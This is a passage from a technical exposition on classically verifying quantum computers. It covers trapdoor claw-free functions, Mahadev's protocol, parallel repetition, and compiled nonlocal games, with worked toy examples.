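2. The prover prepares an equal superposition of all inputs, meaning a bit b and a string x, and computes f_b(x) in additional qubits. It measures these additional qubits and reports the result y.
3. The verifier flips a coin and asks for either a preimage or an equation.
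4. For a preimage, the prover measures its remaining qubits in the Z basis and reports b and x. The verifier checks that f_b(x) = y.
5. For an equation, the prover measures the same qubits in the X basis and reports a bit c and a string d. The verifier finds x₀ and x₁ with the trapdoor and checks that c = d·(x₀ ⊕ x₁).

Here x₀ ⊕ x₁ has a 1 wherever x₀ and x₁ differ and a 0 elsewhere. The product of two strings is 1 if the number of positions where both have a 1 is odd, and 0 otherwise.

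A toy example with three-bit strings shows why an honest prover passes. The functions are small enough to write out:

| x | 000 | 001 | 010 | 011 | 100 | 101 | 110 | 111 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| f₀(x) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| f₁(x) | 6 | 5 | 8 | 7 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 3 |

The prover's superposition has 16 terms. Suppose it measures the output and gets 3. Only the two inputs that lead to 3 remain:

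( |0⟩|010⟩ + |1⟩|111⟩ ) / √2.

If the verifier asks for a preimage, a Z measurement gives either 0 and 010 or 1 and 111, and both answers pass.

If the verifier asks for an equation, the prover measures all four qubits in the X basis and writes 0 for "+" and 1 for "−". The amplitude of the outcome c, d is

( (−1)^(d·010) + (−1)^(c + d·111) ) / (4√2).

For d = 110, the first term is −1, because 110 and 010 share a single 1. The second term is (−1)^c, because 110 and 111 share two 1s. The terms cancel if c is 0 and add up if c is 1, so the prover can only get c = 1. The verifier calculates 010 ⊕ 111 = 101, finds that 110·101 = 1, which equals c, and accepts.

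Likewise, for every d, exactly one value of c is possible, and it is the right one. Vidick derives this rule for strings of any length. The verifier has to reject d = 000, because c is then always 0 and a prover can give that answer without knowing the claw. An honest prover gets d = 000 one time in eight in this example, but almost never with strings of realistic length.

### Rewinding a classical program

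A classical program can answer the first question by picking an input, such as 0 and 010, and computing the output, 3. It keeps the input in case the verifier asks for it. If the verifier asks for an equation instead, the program can guess c and be right half the time. This strategy passes 75 percent of the tests.

To show that no efficient classical program does better, we can imagine running the program twice from the same point. After it reports y, its entire state is a list of bits, so we can save a copy. We ask for a preimage, then restore the saved state and ask for an equation. If the program answers the first question correctly with probability p and the second with probability r, it answers both correctly for the same y with probability at least p + r − 1. A program that passes each kind of test 90 percent of the time would therefore give both correct answers at least 80 percent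 of the time.

Brakerski and colleagues prove that if LWE is hard, no efficient algorithm can produce both answers noticeably more than half the time. So p + r is at most about 3/2, and since the verifier asks each question half the time, the program passes with probability at most about 3/4. An efficient classical program therefore has less than a one-in-a-million chance of passing 49 tests in a row. The verifier can use new functions for every test, as in the version described in *On the Construction of Trapdoor Claw-Free Functions with Certifiable Key* (2026). Only the proof uses rewinding, to show that a successful cheating program could be turned into an attack on LWE.

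The argument does not apply to a quantum prover, because its measurement is irreversible. In the toy example, a prover that has measured the preimage 010 is left with the state |0⟩|010⟩. An X measurement now gives c = 0 and c = 1 equally often, whatever d is, so the equation is right only half the time. The prover can't save a copy of its state beforehand, because an unknown quantum state can't be copied. It can start again, but the chance of getting the same y is only 1/8 in the toy example and negligible with long strings.

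### The adaptive hardcore bit

The rewinding argument needs a stronger assumption than that claws are hard to find, because rewinding the program gives only one preimage and one bit of information about the other. For example, if x₀ and x₁ always had the same first bit, claws might still be hard to find, but a classical program could pass every test by answering d = 100…0 and c = 0.

Brakerski and colleagues therefore require a stronger property, the adaptive hardcore bit. Under this property, no efficient algorithm, classical or quantum, can use only the public description of the functions to output a preimage of some y, an allowed string d and the correct bit d·(x₀ ⊕ x₁) with probability noticeably above one half. The property is called adaptive because the algorithm may choose d after studying the functions.

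The proof that the LWE functions have this property uses a secret s made only of 0s and 1s. Suppose one entry of x₀ is 6, or 110 in binary. If the matching entry of the secret is 0, that entry of x₁ is also 6. If it is 1, the entry of x₁ is 5, or 101. The two binary strings therefore differ by either 000 or 011, depending on that entry of the secret. Taken over all the entries, d·(x₀ ⊕ x₁) shows whether the number of 1s in a certain part of the secret is even or odd, and anyone with x₀ and d can work out which part.

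To show that nobody can predict such a bit from A and u, the proof replaces A with a matrix that compresses s and loses most of the information about it. If LWE is hard, no efficient algorithm can tell the two matrices apart. With the new matrix, even an algorithm with unlimited time could do little better than guess the bit, whichever part of the secret it chose. An efficient algorithm that predicted the bit for the original A would therefore do worse on the new matrix, and this difference would tell the matrices apart. So no such algorithm can exist if LWE is hard.

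The same property also limits what a quantum prover can do. If the prover could make its two measurements one after the other without much disturbance, it would obtain a preimage and an equation for the same y. Brakerski and colleagues show that a device that reliably passes must make two measurements whose bases are almost always close to 45 degrees apart, like Z and X on a qubit in the state |+⟩. This is similar to what the CHSH game shows about two separated provers, but it applies to a single device. It also means that the device's choice of preimage is random, which the paper uses to certify random numbers.

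### A weaker verifier with a secret

In this test, the verifier has less computing power than the prover but can calculate both x₀ and x₁, which the prover can't. The verifier can do this because it made the puzzle, generating A together with a trapdoor. Generating the two together is easy, but finding a trapdoor for a given A is as hard as solving LWE. *The Quantum Wave in Computing*, Vidick's post on Quantum Frontiers, describes this asymmetry as the source of the verifier's leverage over the prover.

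Broadbent's verifier also has a secret, the key of the one-time pad, but her prover receives no information about it. In the LWE test, the prover has enough information to find the claws, but not enough time. A prover with unlimited computing power could find them and pass every test classically, so the guarantee is that of an argument system. But the prover has to break the functions while the test is running, so an attack on LWE discovered years later would not cast doubt on an old result unless the prover had already known of it.

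### A Bell test with one device

Few functions are known to have an adaptive hardcore bit. *Classically-Verifiable Quantum Advantage from a Computational Bell Test* (Kahanamoku-Meyer, Choi and colleagues, 2021) removes the need for one by replacing the equation question with a version of the CHSH game, so any trapdoor claw-free function works. The paper combines f₀ and f₁ into a single function f, in which every output has two preimages.

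The test begins as before, with the prover reporting y and holding an equal superposition of x₀ and x₁. Half the time, say, the verifier asks for a preimage. Otherwise it sends a random string r. The prover computes r·x in an extra qubit, measures all the other qubits in the X basis and reports the result d. The extra qubit is left in the state

(−1)^(d·x₀) |r·x₀⟩ + (−1)^(d·x₁) |r·x₁⟩,

up to normalisation. This is |0⟩ or |1⟩ if r·x₀ and r·x₁ are equal, and |+⟩ or |−⟩ if they differ. With x₀ = 010 and x₁ = 111, for example, r = 010 gives |1⟩, while r = 110 gives |+⟩ or |−⟩, depending on d. The verifier can work out the state with the trapdoor, but the prover does not know which basis it belongs to.

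The verifier then asks for a measurement at 22.5 or −22.5 degrees, the angles that Bob uses in the CHSH game. For each of the four states, one answer has probability cos²(π/8), or 85.4 percent, and the verifier accepts only that answer. In the CHSH game, Alice's measurement puts Bob's qubit into one of the same four states, and Bob doesn't know which basis she used because the two cannot communicate. In this test, the difficulty of finding claws keeps the basis hidden from the quantum computer.

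The classical limit is again 75 percent, for a program that always answers the preimage question correctly. The proof rewinds the program to get x₀ and then its answers at both angles for the same r. Two correct answers are equal if the qubit should be |0⟩ or |1⟩, and different if it should be |+⟩ or |−⟩, so they show whether r·x₀ equals r·x₁. Since x₀ is known, this gives r·x₁. If the program never made a mistake, setting r to 100, 010 and 001 would reveal x₁ one bit at a time. If it answers correctly 80 percent of the time, both answers are right at least 60 percent of the time. The Goldreich–Levin theorem, a standard result in cryptography, shows how to recover a hidden string from such products as long as they are right noticeably more than half the time. A program that scored above 75 percent would therefore yield a complete claw.

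The test can use the function x² mod N, where N is the product of two large primes and x is at most N/2. *Cryptographic protocols for classically-verifiable quantum advantage and more* (Kahanamoku-Meyer, 2023) gives the example N = 35, for which 4² and 11² both leave the remainder 16. This claw gives a factor of 35, since 11 − 4 = 7. Finding claws is as hard as factoring N, and the two primes are the trapdoor. A quantum computer could find claws with Shor's algorithm, but the test still works because the proof only has to rule out classical programs. For n-bit numbers, evaluating the function takes on the order of n log n gates, compared with n² log n for Shor's algorithm and n² log² n for the LWE function. Kahanamoku-Meyer and colleagues estimated that a convincing test would need about 1,000 qubits and 100,000 layers of gates.

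A direct version of the test requires the whole circuit to run with a fidelity of about 83 percent, where 100 percent means no errors. Replacing the function with (kx)² mod k²N lowers this requirement. The new function's outputs are all multiples of k², and most errors produce an output that is not, so the prover can discard it and try again. In simulations with 512-bit inputs, a fidelity of 10 percent was then enough, though the run took 4.7 times as long. Discarding unanswered rounds in the CHSH game would let the provers cheat, but discarding outputs is safe here because the prover does so before it learns which question the verifier will ask.

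These tests still require the prover to keep its qubits intact while it waits for the next question. Gheorghiu (2026), in *Verifiable quantum advantage in extremely low depth*, describes a version by Arabadjieva and colleagues in which the prover sends y and the equation together and the verifier never asks for a preimage. It assumes that one can efficiently extract a preimage from the input and random bits of any classical program that outputs a valid y. The test relies on this being false for quantum computers, which can measure y without having either preimage. Gheorghiu then makes the quantum circuit much shallower, but must also assume a stronger form of the adaptive hardcore bit, which nobody has yet derived from LWE.

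## Mahadev's protocol for one prover

Mahadev (2018), in *Classical Verification of Quantum Computations*, extended the cryptographic test of quantumness so that the prover can supply its own quantum state. The verifier learns the results of measuring each of that state's qubits in the Z or X basis, while exchanging only classical messages. Morimae and Fitzsimons's energy test requires the verifier only to measure qubits in these two bases, so a fully classical verifier can now run the test with one quantum computer. This was the first single-prover protocol to meet Gottesman's challenge, assuming that LWE is hard.

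### Committing to a qubit

Suppose the prover holds one qubit, α₀|0⟩ + α₁|1⟩, and the verifier sends it a pair of trapdoor claw-free functions, f₀ and f₁. Leaving out the noise, the prover adds an equal superposition of all inputs x. It computes f₀(x) where the qubit is 0 and f₁(x) where the qubit is 1, then measures the output. It reports the result y and keeps the state

α₀|0⟩|x₀⟩ + α₁|1⟩|x₁⟩,

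where x₀ and x₁ are the two inputs that lead to y. The amplitudes survive this measurement. Every output has exactly one preimage under each function, so all values of y are equally likely whatever α₀ and α₁ are, and y reveals nothing about the qubit.

The prover can't easily get its original qubit back because, as Vidick explains, the operation that erases x₀ and x₁ seems to require knowing both. Cryptographers call this kind of binding step a commitment. Vidick compares the classical version to handing over a locked safe containing a note that the sender can no longer change.

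The three-bit functions from the previous section show how the verifier gets an X result. If the qubit is 0.6|0⟩ + 0.8|1⟩ and y is 3, the prover holds

0.6|0⟩|010⟩ + 0.8|1⟩|111⟩.

It measures all four qubits in the X basis and reports a bit c for the first and a string d for the other three. The amplitude of each outcome is

( 0.6 (−1)^(d·010) + 0.8 (−1)^(c + d·111) ) / 4.

For d = 110, this is 0.05 if c is 0 and −0.35 if c is 1, so c is 1 in 98 percent of cases. A direct X measurement of the original qubit would instead give "+", which we write as 0, in 98 percent of cases. The verifier corrects this by finding both preimages with the trapdoor and recording

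m = c ⊕ d·(x₀ ⊕ x₁).

Here x₀ ⊕ x₁ = 101. For d = 110, d·(x₀ ⊕ x₁) = 1, so the verifier flips c. For d = 010, the product is 0, so the verifier leaves c unchanged, and c is already 0 in 98 percent of cases. The recorded bit m has the right probabilities for every d.

### A Z result that y already fixes

For a Z result, the verifier sends a pair of injective functions, g₀ and g₁, which have no outputs in common. Each output now has only one preimage, so measuring it collapses the prover's state to |b⟩|x_b⟩, where b = 0 with probability |α₀|². The verifier uses its trapdoor to find b from y, so the prover cannot change the result after reporting y. For example, if g₀ had the outputs 1 to 8 and g₁ the outputs 9 to 16, the qubit above would produce an output greater than 8 in 64 percent of runs.

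With functions this small, the prover would notice which kind it had received. In the LWE version, both kinds are pairs of functions of the form Ax + noise and Ax + u + noise. For claw-free functions, u is As + e, as before, and for injective functions it is a list of random numbers. Such a list almost never fits any secret. With four unknowns, arithmetic modulo 17 and errors of at most 1, fewer than one list in ten billion fits 20 equations. When no secret fits, the noise is too small to make the outputs of the two functions overlap. Distinguishing As + e from random numbers is a standard form of the LWE problem, so an efficient prover can't tell the two kinds of function apart if LWE is hard.

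After receiving y, the verifier flips a coin to choose between a test round and a measurement round, which Mahadev calls a Hadamard round. As in the test of quantumness, the prover reports a bit and a preimage in a test round, and c and d in a measurement round. The table shows what the verifier does with the answers.

| | Claw-free functions (for an X result) | Injective functions (for a Z result) |
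|---|---|---|
| Test round | checks that the preimage leads to y | checks that the preimage leads to y |
| Measurement round | records c ⊕ d·(x₀ ⊕ x₁) | ignores c and d, reads b from y |

The prover does the same in both columns and never learns which basis the verifier chose.

### The full protocol

To check a computation, the verifier and the prover first translate the circuit into an XZ Hamiltonian, as in the measure-only protocol. They then exchange four messages:

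1. The verifier secretly picks a random product of X and Z for each copy of the ground state that it will test. This determines the bases of the qubits it needs, and it assigns Z to the rest. For each qubit it sends an independent pair of functions of the matching kind.
2. The prover prepares many copies of the history state, commits to every qubit and reports all the outputs. The qubits can be entangled with one another.
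3. The verifier flips one coin and announces either a test round or a measurement round for all the qubits.
4. The prover measures and reports its answers. In a test round, the verifier accepts if every preimage is right. In a measurement round, it decodes the results and accepts if enough products have the sign that lowers the energy.

An honest prover with a true claim passes almost every time. Mahadev proves that a cheating prover with a false claim passes with probability at most about 3/4. This bound can't be lowered below 1/2, because a cheating prover can always commit honestly to some state, pass every test round and fail only in measurement rounds.

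Mahadev's protocol, like Grilo's, is not blind. *Time-Delayed Publicly Verifiable Quantum Computation for Classical Verifiers* (2026) describes a different approach by Gheorghiu and Vidick, in which the verifier uses classical messages to make the prover prepare certain single-qubit states. These states can replace the secret qubits that the verifier sends in the older blind protocols.

### What passing the test round implies

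In the measure-only protocol, the verifier receives qubits one by one and measures their state directly. In Mahadev's protocol, it receives only strings of bits, which a classical computer could have produced. The soundness proof must therefore show that the decoded results could have come from measuring one quantum state in the chosen bases. The energy test then completes the proof, because every state has too high an energy if the circuit rejects.

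Mahadev starts with a prover that passes every test round. One can describe any prover as an honest one that applies some extra operation before each set of measurements. The operation before the test-round measurements cannot affect y, which the prover has already reported, so we can pretend that it happened before the report. The prover then measures honestly in test rounds, and its only remaining attack is an operation U in measurement rounds. Since its preimages are always right, its state after reporting y must be

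|0⟩|x₀⟩|ψ₀⟩ + |1⟩|x₁⟩|ψ₁⟩

for claw-free functions and |b⟩|x_b⟩|ψ_b⟩ for injective ones. Here ψ₀ and ψ₁ describe everything else in the device, and their lengths take the place of α₀ and α₁.

A real prover may fail some tests. But checking a preimage requires only the public functions, so the prover could run the check itself and start again until it passed. With this idea, Mahadev replaces a prover that fails with probability p with one that never fails, which changes the distribution of the results by at most about √p. If the prover always gives valid answers in measurement rounds, its chance of getting a false claim accepted is therefore at most about

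½(1 − p) + ½√p.

This is largest at p = 1/4, where it equals 62.5 percent. Mahadev's bound of 3/4 also covers provers that sometimes give invalid answers in measurement rounds.

### Why the results come from a single state

Some attacks do no harm. If the prover applies a Z to its committed qubit just before the final measurements, the Z results don't change, because they come from y. The X results change exactly as if the prover had committed to 0.6|0⟩ − 0.8|1⟩, so a single state still explains both sets of results. The same is true of any attack that doesn't disturb a Z measurement of the committed qubit.

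A harmful attack would produce results that no qubit can give, such as always 0 in the Z basis and always "+" in the X basis. To get 0 in the Z basis, the prover can pick an input x₀, apply the first function and report the output, which a classical computer can do. Its X results should then be random. To get "+" every time, it would have to report c and d with c = d·(x₀ ⊕ x₁) while already knowing x₀. The adaptive hardcore bit property rules this out.

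To cover every attack, Mahadev splits U into a part that flips the committed qubit and a part that doesn't. Each part alone is harmless, because a flip just before an X measurement has no effect, but interference between them could be harmful. This interference would cancel if the prover tossed a coin and, on heads, applied a Z both before and after U, since X and Z anticommute. So Mahadev only needs to show that no efficient observer could notice these two extra Z operations.

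Suppose first that the committed qubit and its preimage have definite values, as if someone had measured them. The Z before U then does nothing, and the Z after U flips the decoded result. Detecting the flip would amount to knowing both d·(x₀ ⊕ x₁) and a preimage, which the adaptive hardcore bit property again rules out.

This leaves the interference between x₀ and x₁, where the proof has to show that nobody can detect a Z on the committed qubit. In the example, applying a Z to the first qubit of the preimage gives

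0.6|0⟩|010⟩ − 0.8|1⟩|111⟩,

just as a Z on the committed qubit would. This happens because the two preimages differ in their first bit. If they agreed there, the operation would change at most the overall sign, which no measurement can detect. Anyone who could detect a Z on the committed qubit could therefore find out whether the preimages differ in a given bit. Mahadev requires the functions to keep such information secret too: for some fixed string d, the bit d·(x₀ ⊕ x₁) is the same for every claw, but no efficient algorithm can work it out.

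The proof then repeats this argument one qubit at a time. It uses LWE to establish both hardcore-bit properties and to hide which kind of function each qubit has. If the prover could recognise injective functions, it could commit to one state for Z measurements and a different one for X measurements. The proof requires LWE to be hard even when the modulus exceeds the noise by a factor that grows faster than any polynomial. This is a stronger assumption than the hardness of LWE with more noise, but cryptographers often make it.

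Vidick stresses that the state in the proof never has to exist in the device. It is a mathematical object defined from the prover's operations. Measuring it could give results that differ from the reported ones, but no efficient calculation could distinguish the two. This is enough for the verifier, because its energy check is an efficient calculation.

### Parallel repetition

Repeating the protocol one run after another shrinks the error, but each run has to wait for the previous one. Running all the copies at once would keep the exchange to four messages, but the prover could entangle its answers across the copies. The classical proofs that parallel repetition works also involve rewinding the prover many times, which is possible for quantum provers only in special cases.

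*Non-interactive classical verification of quantum computation* (Alagic, Childs and colleagues, 2019) gives another proof. It shows that when the claim is false, the states that let an efficient prover pass a test round are almost orthogonal to those that let it pass a measurement round. The prover's chances of passing the two kinds of round therefore add up to at most about 1, so it passes a randomly chosen round at most about half the time. This lowers Mahadev's bound of 3/4 to the best possible value.

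With k copies there are 2ᵏ combinations of rounds, and the states that pass any two different combinations are again almost orthogonal. The prover's chances of passing each combination therefore add up to at most about 1, so it passes a random combination with probability at most about 2⁻ᵏ. Twenty copies bring the error below one in a million. Chia, Chung and Yamakawa, in *Classical Verification of Quantum Computations with Efficient Verifier*, gave a different proof that parallel repetition works.

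### Removing the interaction

Alagic and colleagues also moved the verifier's first message into a set-up phase. In Mahadev's protocol, this message depends on the circuit, because the verifier chooses bases to match the products it wants to measure. Random bases match a given two-qubit product a quarter of the time. With about four times as many copies of the ground state, the verifier can therefore choose bases at random and publish its functions before anyone chooses a circuit. A single set-up then works for any number of provers and circuits.

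The verifier's only other message is its random choice of rounds. The Fiat–Shamir method, a standard cryptographic technique, lets the prover generate this choice by feeding the circuit, the functions and its own reported outputs into a public hash function, which turns any input into a short string that looks random. As a result, the prover sends just one message after the set-up.

Parallel repetition has to come before a hash function is used to choose the rounds. With a single copy, the prover could keep making new commitments until the hash function selected a test round, which would take two attempts on average. With k copies, getting only test rounds takes about 2ᵏ attempts, or about 2^(k/2) with a quantum search.

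The security proof uses the quantum random oracle model, which treats the hash function as a perfectly random function that everyone can query, even in superposition. No real hash function is perfectly random, and Alagic and colleagues left open whether the protocol stays sound with any particular one.

They also built a zero-knowledge version, in which the verifier learns only that the claim is true. The prover sends a proof that its answers would pass the verifier's checks, rather than the answers themselves. The prover must not see the trapdoors, so it constructs this proof from encrypted copies of them. A trusted third party must carry out the set-up. *Classical zero-knowledge arguments for quantum computations* (2019) had already combined zero knowledge with Mahadev's measurement protocol, but its protocol needed more interaction.

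### Short proofs and random samples

In all these versions, the verifier handles functions and answers for every qubit, so its work grows with the computation. Chia and colleagues reduced the verifier's running time to a power of the logarithm of the problem's size, but relied on a random oracle. Bartusek and colleagues removed the random oracle in *Succinct Classical Verification of Quantum Computation* (2022). Their verifier sends a short program from which the prover generates all the functions. The prover replies with a short hash of its answers, then uses a known type of short classical argument to prove that the hashed answers would pass the verifier's checks.

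The program has to work without revealing the trapdoors, so both results depend on indistinguishability obfuscation, a way of scrambling programs to hide their inner workings. *Succinct arguments for QMA from standard assumptions via compiled nonlocal games* (2024) points out that the known way to build it from standard assumptions relies on some that quantum computers could break. That paper avoids obfuscation by starting from nonlocal games instead of Mahadev's protocol. *A Modular Approach to Succinct Arguments for QMA* (2026) also avoids it, using suitable hash functions and a method for giving the prover a qubit in a basis the prover doesn't know. Hash functions alone are enough for short arguments about classical computations, but *Succinct Arguments for QMA in the Quantum Random Oracle Model* (2026) notes that all the known short arguments for quantum computations with a classical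 verifier need more structured mathematical assumptions.

Mahadev's protocol checks answers to yes-or-no questions, but many quantum programs produce random samples. *The Entire Quantum Computer on a Classical Leash* proves that, if LWE is hard, a classical verifier can check samples from any distribution that a quantum computer can generate efficiently. *A Modular Approach* keeps the messages short for this task too, but guarantees only that the error shrinks as an inverse polynomial.

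### A barrier to one-message proofs

No one has reduced Mahadev's four messages to a set-up and a single message without idealising the hash function. *Separating Non-Interactive Classical Verification of Quantum Computation from Falsifiable Assumptions* (Barhoush, Morimae and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason why this may be hard. The result concerns QMA, where the certificate, or witness, is a quantum state. Mahadev's protocol also works for QMA if the prover has copies of the witness.

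Barhoush and colleagues show that no quantum black-box reduction can base one-message verification of QMA on a falsifiable assumption, unless the assumption is false. Cryptographers usually justify a protocol with a black-box reduction, a procedure that uses only a cheating prover's inputs and outputs to turn any successful cheating prover into an attack on the assumption behind the protocol. An assumption is falsifiable if an efficient challenger can test it by playing a game against an attacker. LWE is falsifiable because the challenger can hand out equations and check the attacker's answer.

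Their argument considers a cheating prover with unlimited computing power that produces false claims with valid-looking proofs. No efficient observer can distinguish these from true claims with honest proofs. A reduction must turn even this prover into an attack that breaks the assumption. But an efficient program could imitate the cheating prover by generating true claims together with their witnesses and proving them honestly. The reduction is also efficient, so it can't distinguish the imitator from the cheating prover and would break the assumption with either one. The reduction and the imitator would then form an efficient attack, so the assumption would be false.

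The argument requires a QMA problem whose true and false instances a quantum computer cannot tell apart, even with help finding classical certificates. Nobody has proved that such a problem exists, though Barhoush and colleagues construct one relative to an oracle. The barrier also applies only to protocols that must stay sound when the prover chooses its false claim after seeing the set-up.

The result does not apply to BQP, the class that matters for checking an ordinary quantum computer. A quantum computer can decide whether a BQP claim is false, so a reduction could distinguish the cheating prover from the imitator. Barhoush and colleagues expect a similar barrier for BQP when both the reduction and the challenger are classical, but they haven't proved it, so a one-message protocol for BQP based on LWE remains possible.

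### Checking a quantum witness without destroying it

For a BQP problem, the prover can make as many copies of the history state as it needs by rerunning the circuit, but for a QMA problem it may have only one copy of the witness and no way to make another. Quantum money, for example, is a proposed kind of banknote made of a quantum state that nobody can copy. To prove ownership of a banknote with the earlier protocols, the owner would need many copies of it and would lose them all.

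Kalai, Khurana and Raizes (2026), in *How to Classically Verify a Quantum Cat without Killing it*, give a protocol that needs only one copy. Its soundness error is negligible if LWE is hard. If a quantum verifier would accept the witness almost with certainty, the classical verifier does too, and the prover gets the witness back almost undisturbed. Weaker witnesses have less chance of success. If a quantum verifier accepts valid witnesses with probability at least a and invalid ones with probability at most b, an honest prover passes with probability at least about

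(a − b) / (2 − a − b),

which is 1/3 for the usual values of 2/3 and 1/3.

The protocol uses functions that also come in two kinds. One kind lets the prover commit to a superposition of possible answers and later recover it with the verifier's help, while the other makes the commitment fix a single answer. The prover keeps its answers in superposition and proves only that the verifier would accept them. The witness is disturbed only by revealing whether the verifier accepts, which has almost no effect if acceptance was nearly certain.

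The prover can therefore reuse the same witness. This matters because a single run of the underlying protocol, which combines Mahadev's measurements with a new kind of Hamiltonian, is a weak test. True claims with good witnesses pass almost every time, but false claims may too. If a false claim failed only one run in a thousand, the verifier would need about 13,800 runs to reduce the error to one in a million. The runs must be sequential because there is only one witness, and Kalai and colleagues leave open whether a constant number of rounds would suffice. The witness is guaranteed to survive only if the verifier is honest.

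## Replacing the second prover with encryption

*Quantum Advantage from Any Non-Local Game* (Kalai, Lombardi and colleagues, 2022) presents a compiler, a fixed procedure that turns any game for two separated provers into a cryptographic protocol for one. The single prover plays Alice first and then Bob. Encryption hides Alice's question from the prover while it plays Bob.

### Computing on data the prover cannot read

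The recipe requires quantum fully homomorphic encryption (QFHE), which lets someone run a quantum circuit on encrypted data without the key. A QFHE scheme has four procedures: generating a secret key, encrypting a message, running a circuit on the encrypted message to get an encrypted result, and decrypting. It is secure if no efficient quantum algorithm can distinguish the encryptions of two messages of the same length.

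The encryption must also preserve entanglement. In a compiled game, the prover runs a circuit on one half of an EPR pair and keeps the other half outside the encryption. After decryption, the result must be correlated with the outside half exactly as if the prover had run the circuit without encryption. Kalai and colleagues show that Mahadev's and Zvika Brakerski's QFHE schemes meet this requirement.

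Brakerski's scheme combines the quantum one-time pad with a classical encryption of the pad's keys. The prover holds XᵃZᵇ|ψ⟩ and encryptions of a and b. After each Clifford gate, the prover updates the encrypted keys itself, as Broadbent's verifier does with the unencrypted ones. Other gates leave an error that depends on a key bit, and both schemes use trapdoor claw-free functions to remove it.

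### The CHSH game with one prover

The compiled CHSH game takes four messages:

1. The verifier draws random bits x and y, encrypts x and sends it.
2. The prover prepares an EPR pair. Under encryption, it measures Alice's half at 0 degrees if x is 0 and at 45 degrees if x is 1, and it returns the encrypted answer a.
3. The verifier sends y without encryption.
4. The prover measures Bob's half at 22.5 or −22.5 degrees, depending on y, and returns the answer b.

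The verifier then decrypts a and checks whether a XOR b = x AND y.

Suppose x is 1 and the encrypted answer a is 0. Bob's half is now in the state |+⟩, but the prover knows neither x nor a, so to the prover it could equally well be |0⟩, |1⟩ or |−⟩. If y is also 1, the prover measures at −22.5 degrees and gets the winning answer, 1, with probability 85.4 percent. The single-device Bell test by Kahanamoku-Meyer and colleagues also hides from the prover which of these four states it holds, but that test takes six messages.

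### What the encryption enforces

In a two-prover game, neither Alice nor Bob may learn the other's question. Encryption hides Alice's question x from the single prover when it plays Bob. The prover receives Bob's question y unencrypted, but only after it has returned Alice's answer.

This order is essential. An older method encrypted both questions under separate keys and sent them together. Natarajan and Zhang (2023), in *Bounding the Quantum Value of Compiled Nonlocal Games*, recount that cryptographers doubted this method by 2004 and confirmed their doubts in 2016. With certain encryption schemes, a prover that holds both encrypted questions can produce answers that are more strongly correlated than quantum mechanics allows for two separate provers. In the CHSH game with questions x and y, such answers could be a random bit a and the bit b = a XOR (x AND y), which always win. Keeping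 the questions secret doesn't rule this out, because each answer on its own is random and reveals nothing about the other question.

The same device handles all the qubits throughout, so it can change Bob's half while it plays Alice, and neither the encryption nor the order of the messages prevents this. When it plays Bob, it still has Alice's encrypted question and answer, and it can use them in any way that doesn't require reading them. Tsirelson's proof of the 85.4 percent limit assumes that Alice's measurements commute with Bob's, which is no longer guaranteed, so the limit needs a new proof. The protection also depends on the prover having limited computing power. A prover with unlimited power could decrypt x, return an encrypted 0 as Alice, answer x AND y as Bob, and win every game.

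### Classical cheating

Kalai and colleagues prove that an efficient classical prover scores at most negligibly higher in a compiled game than two classical provers can in the original. For CHSH, a short rewinding argument shows why. After the prover returns its encrypted answer, we save its state, send y = 0 and record its answer b₀. We then restore the state, send y = 1 and record b₁. If both answers win, b₀ equals a and b₁ equals a XOR x, so b₀ XOR b₁ equals x.

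A program that wins 80 percent of its games gives two winning answers at least 60 percent of the time. We could therefore use it to guess the encrypted bit with at least 60 percent accuracy, which would break the encryption. The same calculation rules out any score noticeably above 75 percent.

For an arbitrary game, the proof turns a successful cheating program into an attack on the encryption, and the attack's running time grows exponentially with the length of Alice's question and answer. Games with long messages may therefore need encryption that withstands much longer attacks.

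### Quantum cheating in the CHSH game

This rewinding argument doesn't cover quantum provers, and Kalai and colleagues left open whether a quantum prover could win the compiled CHSH game every time. Natarajan and Zhang proved that it can't win noticeably more than 85.4 percent of the time.

Let B₀ and B₁ be the matrices for the prover's two measurements as Bob, with outcomes ±1. In the score, Alice's answer is multiplied by B₀ + B₁ when x is 0 and by B₀ − B₁ when x is 1. For any B₀ and B₁,

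(B₀ + B₁)² + (B₀ − B₁)² = 4.

Suppose a prover won 90 percent of its games, which corresponds to a Bell value of 3.2. To reach that value, the average of (B₀ + B₁)² over games with x = 0 and the average of (B₀ − B₁)² over games with x = 1 must add up to at least 3.2²/2 = 5.12. If the prover's state looked the same for both values of x, they would add up to 4. The average of (B₀ + B₁)² must therefore be at least 1.12 higher after an encrypted 0 than after an encrypted 1. The prover can estimate this average efficiently with its own two measurement circuits, so it could distinguish the two encryptions.

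More generally, a prover that exceeds the limit by ε creates a difference of at least 16ε. So for any key length, the possible excess is limited by how well an efficient attacker can break the encryption. Natarajan and Zhang also show that if the score is near the limit, B₀ and B₁ must approximately anticommute on the state that remains after Alice's answer. The compiled game therefore certifies a qubit, as the original does.

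### From one game to a whole computation

Natarajan and Zhang used this result to build a protocol for BQP by compiling a game similar to Grilo's. The prover does Alice's part under encryption, teleporting the history state, and then measures all of Bob's qubits in X or all in Z. The encryption hides whether the verifier is estimating the energy or running the Pauli braiding test, so the prover has to measure the same way in both cases.

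The protocol achieves the same result as Mahadev's, but its proof is simpler and doesn't use the adaptive hardcore bit. It works with any QFHE scheme that preserves entanglement or, more generally, any blind protocol that lets a classical verifier delegate a quantum computation. *A Modular Approach to Succinct Arguments for QMA* uses this more general version. The practical gain was smaller than this suggests, because all the QFHE schemes known in 2023 used trapdoor claw-free functions internally.

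In *Succinct arguments for QMA from standard assumptions via compiled nonlocal games*, Tony Metger, Natarajan and Zhang then shortened the messages. They took a self-test with much shorter questions from the proof of MIP\* = RE, compiled it, and proved that it remains sound with a single quantum prover. Hash functions can shorten the answers too.

### Bounds for other games

*Quantum bounds for compiled XOR games and d-outcome CHSH games* (2024) extends the CHSH result to XOR games, in which each answer is one bit and the verifier looks only at whether the two bits agree. Other games are harder because the standard way to bound a game's quantum score can involve sums of several of Alice's measurements. In a compiled game, such a sum describes a state that the prover never holds, and Natarajan and Zhang knew of no efficient way to prepare it. The encryption's security applies only to states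 that an efficient device can prepare, so their argument fails.

*A bound on the quantum value of all compiled nonlocal games* (2024) gives an upper bound on the prover's score in every two-prover game, but only in the limit as the security parameter goes to infinity. In that limit, the prover can be treated as two devices that act in turn, with the later device carrying no information about the earlier one's question. Their score is at most the game's commuting-operator value, which is the best score possible when Alice's measurements must commute with Bob's but need not act on separate systems. For CHSH this is still 85.4 percent, because Tsirelson's proof requires only that the measurements commute. *Bounding the asymptotic quantum value of all multipartite compiled non-local games* (2025) extends the result to any number of provers.

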